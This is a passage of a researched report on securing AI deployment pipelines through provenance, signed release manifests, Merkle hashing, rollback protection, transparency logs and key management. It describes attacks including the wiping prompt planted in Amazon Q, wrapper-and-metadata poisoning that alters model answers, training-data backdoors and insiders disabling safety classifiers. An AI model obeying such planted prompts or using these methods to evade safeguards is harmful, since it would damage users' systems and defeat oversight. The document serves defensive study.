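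| External parameters | Which repository and branch to use; 8-bit output |
| Resolved dependencies | Digests of the original weights, the conversion script and its libraries |
| Builder | The company's central build service |

Before loading the classifier, a server computes the classifier's digest, finds the statement with that digest and checks the signature. It must then compare the external parameters with the values it expects. Otherwise it could accept a file built from an attacker's copy of the repository, because a builder that used that copy could truthfully record doing so and sign the record. SLSA therefore treats external parameters as untrusted and requires whoever receives the file to verify them. Its rules for dependencies are looser, and the list of files that the build downloaded is only "best effort" even at the highest build level.

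The provenance record is reliable only if the build system has not been compromised. If SolarWinds had used provenance, its build system would probably have recorded the correct version of the source, because Sunspot swapped the file only while the compiler was running. The build system would then have signed the digest of the backdoored product. SLSA claims only that its higher levels would have made it harder for the attacker to forge provenance and stay on the build system. A draft addition to SLSA, the *Build Environment track*, covers checks on the build environment itself.

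### SLSA's levels for builds and source

SLSA grades builds and source separately. Version 1.0 dropped the original rules for source and covered only builds. The current version, 1.2, restores them in a much more thorough form, according to the November release candidate announcement (SLSA, 2025). The table summarizes the requirements in SLSA's *Build* and *Source*.

| Level | Main requirement | What it adds |
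|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | None | Nothing |
| Build 1 | Provenance exists, though possibly unsigned | Catches honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Exposes changes made after the build |
| Build 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Hinders tampering during the build |
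| Source 1 | The source is under version control | Identifies each version exactly |
| Source 2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the repository records who changed what and when | Makes changes traceable |
| Source 3 | The repository continuously enforces the organization's own rules | Gives evidence that the rules applied |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | Hinders a lone insider |

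A company can reach Build 3, the top build level, with hardly any protection for its source. One employee could then push an edit that disables a classifier, and the build service would package it and sign an accurate record of the build. Source 4 is therefore at least as important as Build 3 for a safety configuration.

Under the source rules, if an administrator switches off a rule and later restores it, the repository can certify compliance with that rule only from the next change onwards, so the gap stays visible. An organization may also permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates libraries, from review, provided that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI coding agent might meet that condition and still follow an instruction that an outsider planted in a bug report. The labels that a repository can put in its signed summary of a version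 stop at Source Level 3, so it is unclear how the repository would certify Level 4.

### XZ: a release that differed from its repository

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and became a maintainer, with authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024 this person released two versions with a backdoor that let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected systems through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March while looking into logins that took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, including Debian, but not Debian's stable release.

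The attacker had split the backdoor between two places. Its main part was in the public repository, disguised as test data for the decompression code. The instructions that unpacked it and inserted it into the program were only in the release archives, the source bundles that distributions download and build, so people who read the repository did not see them.

Rebuilding XZ from the release archive would have given Debian the same backdoored library every time. Provenance from Debian's build machines would have correctly recorded the digest of that archive. To defend against this attack, a build service can make the release archive from the repository and issue provenance showing that it did, so that a maintainer cannot add an extra file by hand.

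Comparing the archive with the repository would also have revealed the extra instructions. But such archives often contain files that tools generate at release time, so a difference is not suspicious in itself. VCAligner, a tool that Li, Jiang and colleagues presented in a paper summarized in Reproducible Builds' July report, matches the contents of a released Python package to the repository version it came from. They tested it on 2,984 packages. Relying on version labels worked for about 85% of them, but left more than 10.3 million repository changes to examine for the rest. Matching by content cut that total to under 65,000. VCAligner also separates files that exist only in the release from files whose contents have changed. An investigator of an XZ-like attack would want to see the release-only files first.

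A rule requiring two reviewers might have helped, but less than one might expect, because Jia Tan had earned the trust of a project with very few active maintainers, and people seldom read compressed test files. SLSA requires repositories to show changes to plain text in a readable form, but only recommends this for other files. AI companies have the same difficulty reviewing changes to model weight files.

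### Amazon Q: a hostile prompt in an AI product

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker added a prompt to the extension telling the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Amazon shipped the prompt in version 1.84.0. SC Media reported that the extension had more than 964,000 total installations, though that figure does not measure how many people had the hostile version.

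Amazon's account of what happened reflects worse on its pipeline than early reports, which suggested that Amazon had accepted a stranger's proposed change. Its build service, CodeBuild, automatically built changes that outsiders proposed, in an environment that also held an access token for the repository. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explained that an attacker could propose a change that read the token from the build machine's memory. The token had permission to write to the repository when it should not have, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the token to commit the code directly, and the next release automatically included that code.

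The security blog mbgsec (2025) reconstructed the next steps from the public commits. On the evening of July 13, the attacker prepared a source file containing the prompt. About 20 minutes later, the attacker changed the packaging script to download that file and replace the normal one with it, but only in release builds, so test builds would have contained the harmless file. Amazon released version 1.84.0 four days later. AWS says that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. Outsiders cannot fully check how the attacker stole the token. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reported that AWS appeared to be deleting the attacker's proposals and other activity from public view.

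Build provenance would have correctly recorded the official repository and builder. A rebuild in release mode would have matched because it would have downloaded the same hostile file. A rebuild in test mode would not have matched, but a mismatch between the two modes might have looked normal. Cutting off the network during packaging would have worked better because it would have stopped the script from fetching the file. An enforced review rule that also applied to the build service's token would have worked best. Under SLSA's definition, that token should never have counted as a trusted robot, since an outsider was able to take over its identity.

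The table compares the defences across the three attacks.

| Attack | Independent rebuild | Provenance, checked by the recipient | Enforced two-person review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Catches it, on a clean machine | Probably misses it | Misses it: the source was clean |
| XZ | Misses it from the release archive, catches it from the repository | Catches it only if the archive itself needs provenance | Might catch it, if someone examines the test data |
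| Amazon Q | Misses it if the rebuild copies the release settings | Misses it: the repository and builder were genuine | Stops it, if the token has no exemption |

Provenance does badly against these attacks partly because the official build system ran the build in two of them. It works much better against another pattern, which GitHub described in April 2026, according to Chainguard's *Proven, not promised*. Attackers break into a pipeline, steal publishing credentials, and distribute malicious packages from their own machines. Chainguard has a commercial interest here because it sells software images with provenance, but the logic is sound. A package from an attacker's machine cannot carry a record signed by the official builder, so a computer that requires such a record will not install it.

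### What an AI company can rebuild

Much of an AI service is ordinary software. It usually runs from *container images*, files that bundle a program with its libraries and parts of an operating system. Debian publishes reproducible container images, so an AI company can start from one and add its own programs with fixed versions and timestamps. Python packages may be a nuisance, but the company can build them once from source and keep the results.

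Threshold files and exemption lists need no build, so the digest of the deployed file should equal the digest of the approved one. Prompts are often harder to check, because software may assemble them from several pieces for each conversation. In July 2025 such assembly code gave Grok old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. A company can treat the assembly as a build, producing the complete text from the approved pieces and comparing its digest with the digest of the text the model receives. If the prompt includes the current date, Debian's timestamp problem arises here too, and the company can solve it the same way, by replacing the date with a fixed value before comparing.

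The weights also go through steps that a company can repeat. Engineers convert them from the training format to one that suits the servers, which mostly means copying numbers in a fixed order. Then they may *quantize* them, storing each number in fewer bits to make the model faster and cheaper to run. A simple 8-bit method finds the largest weight in a group, ignoring signs, and divides it by 127 to get a scale. It then divides every weight by the scale and rounds to a whole number. For the weights 0.50, −1.27 and 0.013, the scale is 0.01 and the stored values are 50, −127 and 1. None of this is random, so a second machine with the same software and rounding rule should produce the same file.

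More elaborate methods set the rounding by running sample text through the model to see which errors do the most damage. To reproduce the result, a company has to use the same sample text in the same order and make sure the machine adds up numbers in the same order.

Quantization is more worth rebuilding independently than most steps because it changes every byte of the file. An insider could substitute another model at that point, the kind of swap that worries Banerjee and Aarne, without creating a suspicious change in the file's digest, which would change anyway. Repeating the step from the approved weights exposes the swap and takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training. However, the second machine needs a copy of the full weights, which gives thieves another target. A locked-down machine inside the same company, run by a different team, seems a reasonable compromise.

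### Why nobody reruns a frontier training run

A frontier training run occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, so it is too expensive to repeat routinely. A second run would also be very unlikely to produce the same weights, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order in which they add numbers can therefore change the result. In the common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1.

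Training adds up very long lists of numbers, and each chip handles part of a list. The order of addition may depend on which part finishes first, how many chips are working and whether one has failed and been replaced. A different order usually changes the result only minutely, but the next training step starts from the slightly different weights, and over many thousands of steps two runs of the same training drift apart. The same effect makes a finished model's answers vary slightly between servers.

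Engineers can force a fixed order on one type of chip, though this slows the work somewhat. Getting the same result on different chips is harder. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh published a method in 2024 that does the arithmetic at higher precision than the final weights need and rounds after each intermediate step. The rounding removes most differences between chips. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the original trainer records the direction and the checker rounds the same way. They obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the extra precision slows training. Exact repetition still looks realistic for a small safety classifier. The linear probe that screens every exchange in Anthropic's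 system is only a weighted sum, so repeating its training should take little compute once the company has fixed the data and the numbers taken from the main model.

For a large model, someone other than the developer could check the training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the weights at regular intervals and record the digest of each saved copy (a *checkpoint*) and of the data used in between. The checker would then replay a few intervals chosen at random. This gives fairly weak protection against a small intrusion. If an attacker tampered with one interval out of 1,000 and the checker replayed 20, the chance of finding it would be 2%. Unless the replay is exact, the checker also has to accept small differences, and an attacker can try to keep the changes small enough to be accepted.

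Tracing a frontier model's weights to their source therefore depends mainly on signed records, and it matters when those records are signed. A developer that writes the whole record after the training run can make it fit whatever weights it has. If the training system signs each checkpoint's digest during the run and immediately sends the signature to someone outside the training team, anyone who tries to forge the record later has much less freedom. The law does not yet require anything this strict. Reproducible Builds' July report cites Colin Winter of Markovian Protocol, who noted that the EU AI Act requires companies to record events and keep the logs, but not to let outsiders verify that the logs are unaltered.

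### Bills of materials for AI

A *software bill of materials* lists the components of a program. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI, with separate records for the training data, the training code, the weights, the settings and the code that serves the model. Each record has a digest and a signature, and links to the records it depends on. Someone could use these links to trace deployed weights back to the datasets, or to find every model that depends on a library with a newly discovered flaw.

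The TAIBOM paper compares TAIBOM with two established formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, and with model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. It argues that none of these ties the weights to the training data and code in a way that anyone can verify cryptographically. The comparison covers which features each format has for four uses. It does not measure how often TAIBOM would catch tampering or how much work it would add to a large training run, so the case for TAIBOM is still theoretical.

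One of the four uses is detecting poisoned training data, but a signed digest only reveals changes made to a dataset after signing. If the harmful documents were already in it, every check passes. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and so few documents could easily be in a dataset before anyone signs it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to filter training data for poisoned content as well as keep auditable records of its origin.

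TAIBOM also focuses more on how a model was made than on the safeguards around it. Its settings record could presumably hold a system prompt or a classifier's threshold, but Safronov and colleagues do not discuss these or exemption lists. An AI company that adopted the format would have to add those entries itself. Otherwise, it could trace its weights back to every dataset but would have no record of who had switched off the classifier.

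## Signing weights, prompts and thresholds as one release

Once a company has traced each file to its approved source, it still has to ensure that its servers load exactly those files, in the right combination. It can list every file in a release, along with its digest, in a *manifest* and put one digital signature on the whole list. A server that checks the signature and the digests will reject a swapped model or an edited threshold. Signing adds little overhead, but a valid signature doesn't show that a release is current or that its files remain intact after loading.

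### A small manifest

Suppose a company issues release 42 of a chat service. Its manifest might look like this, with invented digests cut to eight characters.

| File | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| release.json | Release 42, valid until 31 December | 7d10c2ae |
| weights-1.bin | First third of the model's weights | a93f5e01 |
| weights-2.bin | Second third | 0c6be7d4 |
| weights-3.bin | Last third | f2187a9b |
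| classifier.bin | Weights of the safety classifier | 58e4d03c |
| thresholds.json | Blocking threshold: 2.5 | 91c4b6f8 |
| prompt.txt | System prompt | 3ba20e75 |
| exemptions.json | Accounts exempt from the classifier | e60d914f |
| monitoring.json | Sampling rate and alert address | 1f7ac853 |

Before loading anything, the server uses the company's public key to check the signature on the manifest. It then computes each file's digest and compares it with the one listed in the manifest. Suppose an intruder changes the threshold on the server from 2.5 to 5, which in the earlier invented example let most harmful requests through. The digest of thresholds.json is now, say, c07e2b19 instead of 91c4b6f8, so the server refuses to load the release. The intruder could write the new digest into the manifest, but then the manifest would no longer match its signature.

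If the company itself changes the threshold, its signing system issues release 43. It recomputes the digests of thresholds.json and release.json, copies the other seven from release 42 and signs the new list. A server already running release 42 finds seven digests unchanged, so it loads only the two small files.

Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine this month's classifier with last year's threshold file and every signature would still be valid. That combination can be dangerous even if each file was safe in its original release, because a threshold only makes sense for the classifier it was set for. After retraining, a score of 2.5 may mean something quite different.

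The server also has to reject anything not on the list, including settings that reach it by other routes, such as command-line options. The undeclared chat template in the small trial described earlier was a gap of this kind. Writing a complete list is probably the hardest part, since engineers keep adding settings and few think of a formatting template as a safety file.

### The OpenSSF format and its users

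The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signed manifests in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in a bundle with its digest, under one signature. This file is stored separately beside the model, so nobody has to repackage the weights. The bundle can include configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads. Signers can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate from their company, or "keyless" signing, which ties a short-lived key to a login.

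The format accepts any kind of file, so a company could include its thresholds, prompts and exemption list, but the announcement contains no instruction to do so. The format also has a section for custom notes, which awaits further support, according to the announcement. Until that support arrives, a company can put the release number and expiry date in an ordinary file, as in the example above, and the signature will cover them.

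Employees of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer wrote the announcement, with thanks to contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool that implements the format, with one command to sign a model and another to verify it. HiddenLayer says that NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, which both distribute models, are "actively adopting" the standard.

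That describes publishers who sign, and gives little indication of how many people verify what they download. A signature has no effect if the server doesn't check it before loading the model. The announcement does not name Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI as contributors. They may well sign their own releases another way, since a company that serves its own model doesn't need a public format. Anthropic's published requirement for signed commits covers changes to certain code repositories, not whether a server refuses to load an unsigned threshold.

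### What happens when only the weights carry a signature

Companies that sign their releases often sign only the weights and the program packages. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what an attacker could do with two of the remaining files: the *wrapper*, the code that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and the *metadata*, a settings file that the wrapper reads. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put matching values in the metadata. If both were present and matched, the wrapper altered the model's finished answer. A scanner that read either file alone did not detect the attack.

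The alteration was harmless, usually a banner or disclaimer added to the answer. Across fifteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it appeared in 90% to 100% of cases without any defence and in 73% to 82% when only the weights and packages were signed. The drop is surprising, because signing the weights doesn't affect what the wrapper does. Arif and colleagues attribute the variation to how the output was formatted, parsed and filtered, so the drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps.

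The attack fails if the signature also covers the wrapper and the metadata, and the server verifies the whole bundle before running it. Arif and colleagues argue this from the design and did not measure it, but the argument is sound because the altered files have different digests. The protection also depends on whose signature the server accepts. In their scenario, a malicious developer downloads a genuine model, adds the two altered files and uploads the bundle under a trustworthy-looking name. That developer can also sign the bundle, so a user who accepts any valid signature would run it. Requiring the original publisher's key would prevent this.

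Inside an AI company, an employee could carry out the same attack by getting two routine-looking edits approved a week apart. The manifest would then list both edited files. A single signature guarantees that the server runs the combination the company approved, but reviewers still have to look at that combination as a whole to notice what it does.

Developers seem to leave these files out by habit. According to Arif and colleagues, they treat templates and settings as interface code that anyone may adjust, and so keep editing them after signing. Arif and colleagues propose a small program that compares the live wrapper with a trusted digest at each request and records the result, adding less than 0.5% delay. It ignores differences in spacing and comments so that harmless tidying doesn't stop the service. This tolerance would be a mistake for a system prompt, because spacing and comments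 are part of the model's input.

### Hashing a terabyte

The most common practical objection to verifying a model every time a server loads it is that checking the weights takes too long. Prompts and thresholds take microseconds to hash, but the weights of a large model may fill a terabyte.

A server that reads from storage at 5 gigabytes per second needs 200 seconds to read a terabyte, and hashing can take much longer. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an 8.6-gigabyte model took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that speed, a terabyte would take about 50 minutes. Extra processors can't speed this up, because standard hash functions such as SHA-256 work through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before.

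A *Merkle tree* removes this dependence. The server cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one separately. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, giving half as many digests, and repeats this until a single digest remains, the *root*. With four blocks A, B, C and D, the calculation is:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

where H is the hash function. Any change to block C changes H(C), then the digest of the pair, then the root, so signing the root protects every block. But the server can hash the four blocks at the same time on four processors. In the terabyte example, sixteen processor cores working at a third of a gigabyte per second each would keep pace with the storage, and the whole check would take little longer than reading the file. The manifest above is already a crude version of this, because different machines can check its three weights files at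 once.

The tree also allows partial checks. A terabyte split into one-megabyte blocks gives a million blocks and a tree about 20 levels high. A server can check one block against the signed root using that block and 20 other digests, one from each level, which total 640 bytes. A machine that holds a twentieth of the model can therefore check just its own share. If fine-tuning alters a few layers, the company has to rehash only those layers and the branches above them.

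How well random spot checks work depends on the attack. If someone has swapped in a different model and at least half the blocks differ, 20 randomly chosen blocks will all look correct less than once in a million times. If someone has edited a single block out of a million, the same 20 checks will almost certainly miss it. Spot checks suit frequent monitoring for model swaps, but a server should still check everything when it loads.

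### Moving the check onto the GPU

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of small calculations at once, which suits them to hashing a Merkle tree. Gan and Ghodsi's system cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes after they arrive in GPU memory and gives each block to a separate thread. Its fastest version hashed 11 to 269 times faster than the ordinary processor (CPU). The gains were largest with SHA-3, a newer hash function, and smaller with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Even with SHA-256, one data-centre GPU hashed the 8.6-gigabyte model 52 times faster. At the top speedup, the 26 seconds would fall to about a tenth of a second.

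Gan and Ghodsi want companies to check a model before every use, and they cite an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Anyone with similar access can alter a file long after the company has downloaded and checked it. Their system also works when data goes straight from storage to the GPU, which checking on the main processor would prevent. But the GPU can't hash weights before they arrive. Reading a terabyte of weights at 5 gigabytes per second takes 200 seconds, and a server with enough CPU cores would finish hashing them at about the same time.

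*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, Intel Labs, 2025) proposes a similar design for models too big for one GPU's memory. The GPU loads one chunk, hashes it, frees the memory and loads the next, and the system builds the Merkle tree from the chunk digests. With several GPUs, each hashes its share of the model and they combine the results. The paper also discusses the future use of Intel hardware that could attest to the check itself.

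Their timings seem to be estimates rather than measurements. They estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU, and that a one-terabyte model takes more than tens of minutes on an ordinary processor. Elsewhere they estimate that 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes would take 50 to 100 hours. That is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, which is faster than the "several minutes" they give for a model of that size. They also suggest that a GPU's memory is fast enough to check a terabyte in seconds, but by their figures the link that feeds the GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so transferring the data would alone take about half a minute. Gan and Ghodsi's measurements are a better guide to hashing speed, although the largest model they tested was under 10 gigabytes.

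Spoczynski and Melara are more useful on the interval between checking a file and using it. If the main processor checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, someone who controls the machine can alter them on the way. Hashing the weights where they will run closes that interval, but it is easy to reopen by accident. The paper's sample code reads the model file once to compute the digest and again to load the model, so an attacker who swapped the file between the two reads would get the swapped version loaded. A safe loader loads the model from the same bytes it checked.

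### Changes in memory after loading

Even a perfect check at loading can't detect later changes, and a server may then run for weeks. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, altered a model's weights in GPU memory without write access to them. They used Rowhammer, an old attack on ordinary computer memory in which a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells lose their charge, flipping a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, they found eight bits that they could flip this way.

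One flipped bit cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to about 0.1%, and the accuracy of the best one from 80% to under 0.1%. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with a few bits for the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates everything the model computes from it. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

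The conditions favoured the attacker. The attacking program shared a GPU with its victim, and the GPU's error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, was off. The same attack produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. Turning on error correction would have stopped the attack, but it slows AI tasks by 3% to 10% and reduces usable memory by about 6.5%.

Error correction is now a less secure remedy. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced at least 72,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, up to 23,500 times as many as before. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall too close together for error correction to repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, their attack crashed the GPU about once an hour, and it also took control of the whole machine from an ordinary user's account.

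The second result matters more for the safety of a large AI service. If sabotage made a model get everything wrong, staff would notice within minutes. An intruder who controls the machine can make a less obvious change, such as writing a new threshold into the running program. Administrators can do the same without exploiting the physics of the hardware, and at most companies they are surely the more likely route for tampering.

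A server can repeat the check while it runs. A GPU that hashes 48 gigabytes of weights in the background at one gigabyte per second finishes in 48 seconds. On an A6000, that would use about 0.13% of the memory bandwidth. Loading often rearranges the weights, so the server needs reference digests for them as they sit in memory. It should also check the live thresholds and prompt. A periodic check would catch a flipped bit or a clumsy edit, but someone who controls the machine could switch it off, so it needs support from hardware that reports what the machine has loaded.

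### Old releases with valid signatures

A release's signature stays valid after a newer release replaces it. Suppose release 41 contained a classifier with a known weakness and release 42 fixed it. An attacker can put release 41 back on the servers without a signing key or a forged file, because the company signed all of it. Security engineers call this a *rollback attack*.

The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates that grew out of academic research, guards against replayed old releases by including version numbers and expiry dates in the signed data. A machine that follows the specification stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. This doesn't protect a new server, which has no stored version, or a server that an attacker has cut off from updates. For those cases, the framework adds a small signed statement that identifies the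 current release and expires quickly, often within a day. A server that can't get a fresh statement can detect that something is wrong.

For an AI service, the statement might be "the current release is 42, valid for 24 hours". An attacker could then hold a server on release 41 for a day at most, provided the server has a trustworthy clock. The server also has to keep its record of the highest version where an intruder can't reset it.

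Engineers sometimes need to return to an earlier release, for instance when release 42 crashes. The signing system can then reissue the contents of release 41 as release 43, so that release numbers always increase. The company should also keep a list of releases withdrawn for known safety flaws and prevent any one person on call from restoring them alone. Otherwise, the emergency procedure could be used to restore a flawed release that an attacker wants to exploit.

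Because the statements expire, a signing system outage of more than a day could take down the whole service. One reasonable compromise is to let running servers continue with an expired statement while they alert staff, but to stop new servers from starting. This would give an attacker some extra time, but staff would have been alerted and could use that time to respond.

### Fast changes and daily settings

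Signing everything must still allow for urgent changes, just as review must. The delay comes from finding the people who may approve a release and from sending it to thousands of servers, some of which will still be running the old one an hour later. The cryptography adds little time. Gan and Ghodsi measured about 9 milliseconds to sign a short record, and as the release 43 example showed, a new threshold doesn't require checking the weights again. Retraining a classifier takes days, and hashing and signing the result adds minutes at most.

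A company could sign a stricter release in advance for stopgaps that have to work within minutes. Release 42 might come with a companion whose only difference is a blocking threshold of 2 instead of 2.5. On-call staff could activate it immediately without access to the signing key, and anyone who misused it could at worst annoy users with extra refusals. The companion needs its own expiry date and must be updated whenever the main release is.

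Exemption lists are harder to sign as part of a release because they may change every day. If each new name required a full release, staff would soon move the list into an unsigned database. They might do the same with sampling rates and alert addresses.

The Update Framework's *delegation* mechanism fits this case. The main manifest specifies which key may sign the list instead of including the list's digest. The team that vets customers then signs a new list each day with that key. The main manifest can also require that the list be less than 24 hours old, contain no more than a fixed number of accounts, and change no other setting. The server enforces these limits. An insider on the vetting team could still add one account for a friend, but could not exempt every customer or alter the threshold.

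Delegation brings back some of the risk of separate signatures, because the server now accepts many combinations of list and release. That seems acceptable for an exemption list, since the list means the same thing whichever classifier is running. A threshold should stay in the main manifest with its classifier, and the system prompt should stay there too.

### A public record of every release

Suppose someone who can use the signing key makes a version of release 42 with the classifier switched off, signs it and sends it to a few servers. The signature is valid, the version number is current, and every digest matches. The company's other staff have no reason to suspect this version exists.

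A *transparency log* is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them unnoticed. It addresses this case if servers also require proof that a release's manifest is in the log before loading it. The person with the special version must then log its manifest, or the servers will refuse it. The log entry is public, so the release team finds an entry under the company's key that it did not make.

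Web browsers already rely on this idea. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created a valid certificate for Google's domains, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google then led development of public certificate logs, and its Chrome browser now rejects certificates that lack evidence of logging. Website owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested.

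The log is a Merkle tree in which each release is a block. To prove that a release is present, the log's operator supplies one digest per level of the tree, so a log with a thousand releases needs ten digests. The operator regularly signs the new root as the log grows. Anyone who kept an older root can ask for a short proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. The operator can't produce that proof if an entry in the old tree has been deleted or edited.

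Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, built a small prototype of this for model weights. It signs the digest of a finished model and logs it with the model's version, its dataset and the version of its "alignment policy". Before loading the model, the server checks the digest, the signature, the log entry and whether the recorded details meet the company's rules, and stops if any check fails. Ahi and colleagues call the runtime overhead negligible but give no timings. The log holds only a label for the alignment policy, so if someone edited the prompt or the threshold without changing the label, the prototype would still load the model.

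A log exposes an unannounced release only if someone reads the log. A program can do most of the reading by comparing each new entry with the company's approved releases and, if an entry doesn't match, alerting a team without access to the signing key. A dishonest log operator could also show the servers one version of the log and the readers another. To prevent this, several independent organizations can compare the signed roots they receive and add their own signatures, which the servers then require.

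Publishing digests doesn't reveal a prompt or a customer list, but it can reveal the contents of a very small file. If a file contains only "threshold: 2.5", an outsider who saw its digest could hash every likely value until one matched. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to each such file before hashing it, or put only the digest of the whole manifest in the log.

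## Guarding and dividing the signing keys

A server that loads only signed releases will load any release signed with the right key. An intruder who gets the private key can sign a release with a raised classifier threshold, and every server will accept it. An employee with permission to use the key can do the same.

Companies usually guard signing keys against theft with a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds the key and signs with it without releasing it. To make misuse harder, they can divide the power to sign among several people. In 2023, intruders read US government email using a signing key taken from Microsoft. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained it. In 2025, several authorized signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, unknowingly approved the theft of about $1.5 billion because an altered web page showed them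 a different transaction.

### From generation to destruction

A private key starts as a large random number, which must be unpredictable so that an attacker can't guess it. Ideally the HSM generates the key internally, so that no copy ever exists on an ordinary computer. It then exports only the public key, which the company installs on its servers.

To sign release 42, the release system sends the manifest's digest to the HSM, along with credentials that prove the system is allowed to request signatures. The HSM computes and returns the signature. Opening the device to get at the key is difficult. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes HSMs that can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

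*Rotation* means replacing the key on a schedule. If a company changes its key every month and its servers stop accepting the old one, a thief can use a stolen copy for a month at most. *Revocation* means telling the servers, in an emergency, to reject a key before its planned end. The company then has to decide which earlier releases to keep trusting. A signature carries no reliable date, so a thief can backdate a forged release. A company with a transparency log can keep accepting releases that it logged before the theft. Without a log, it has to check and re-sign everything it still wants to run.

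Rotation also gives engineers practice for the larger job of moving to quantum-resistant signatures. A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in most of today's signature schemes. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the company aims to move its critical products to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029.

At the end of a key's use, the company erases it and every backup, or physically destroys the device.

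An HSM receives a 32-byte digest and signs it if the requester has permission, without checking the content the digest represents. An intruder who controls the release system can therefore submit a tampered manifest and get a valid signature. SolarWinds' real key signed backdoored updates in much the same way, after intruders had altered the build. The HSM still limits the damage, because the intruder can no longer sign once staff cut off their access, whereas a stolen copy of the key works from anywhere until the servers reject it. Many HSMs also count their signatures. If the company has made 42 releases and the HSM has made 43 signatures, staff should investigate the discrepancy.

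### The key Microsoft didn't retire

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The group had a private key that Microsoft used to sign *tokens*, which show a mail server that a user has logged in. With that key, it could forge tokens for almost anyone.

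According to the official account, the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff rotated keys by hand in that part of the login system, and they stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure. Nothing alerted them that an old key was still active. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys.

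The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Developers of the mail system wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which accounts a key covered, so the system accepted a consumer key for business and government email. An AI company would make the same mistake if its servers accepted new weights signed with the key meant for daily exemption lists. The servers have to check what a key may sign as well as whether the signature is valid.

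Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that the computer saves when the program fails. It said that the dump had contained the key and that staff had moved the dump to a less protected network. In March 2024, four months after telling the Board that the post was inaccurate, Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer, but it lacked the logs to determine which was correct.

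The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, using logs available only with a more expensive Microsoft licence. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to private keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. It also recommended rotating keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and keeping them isolated in HSMs where feasible.

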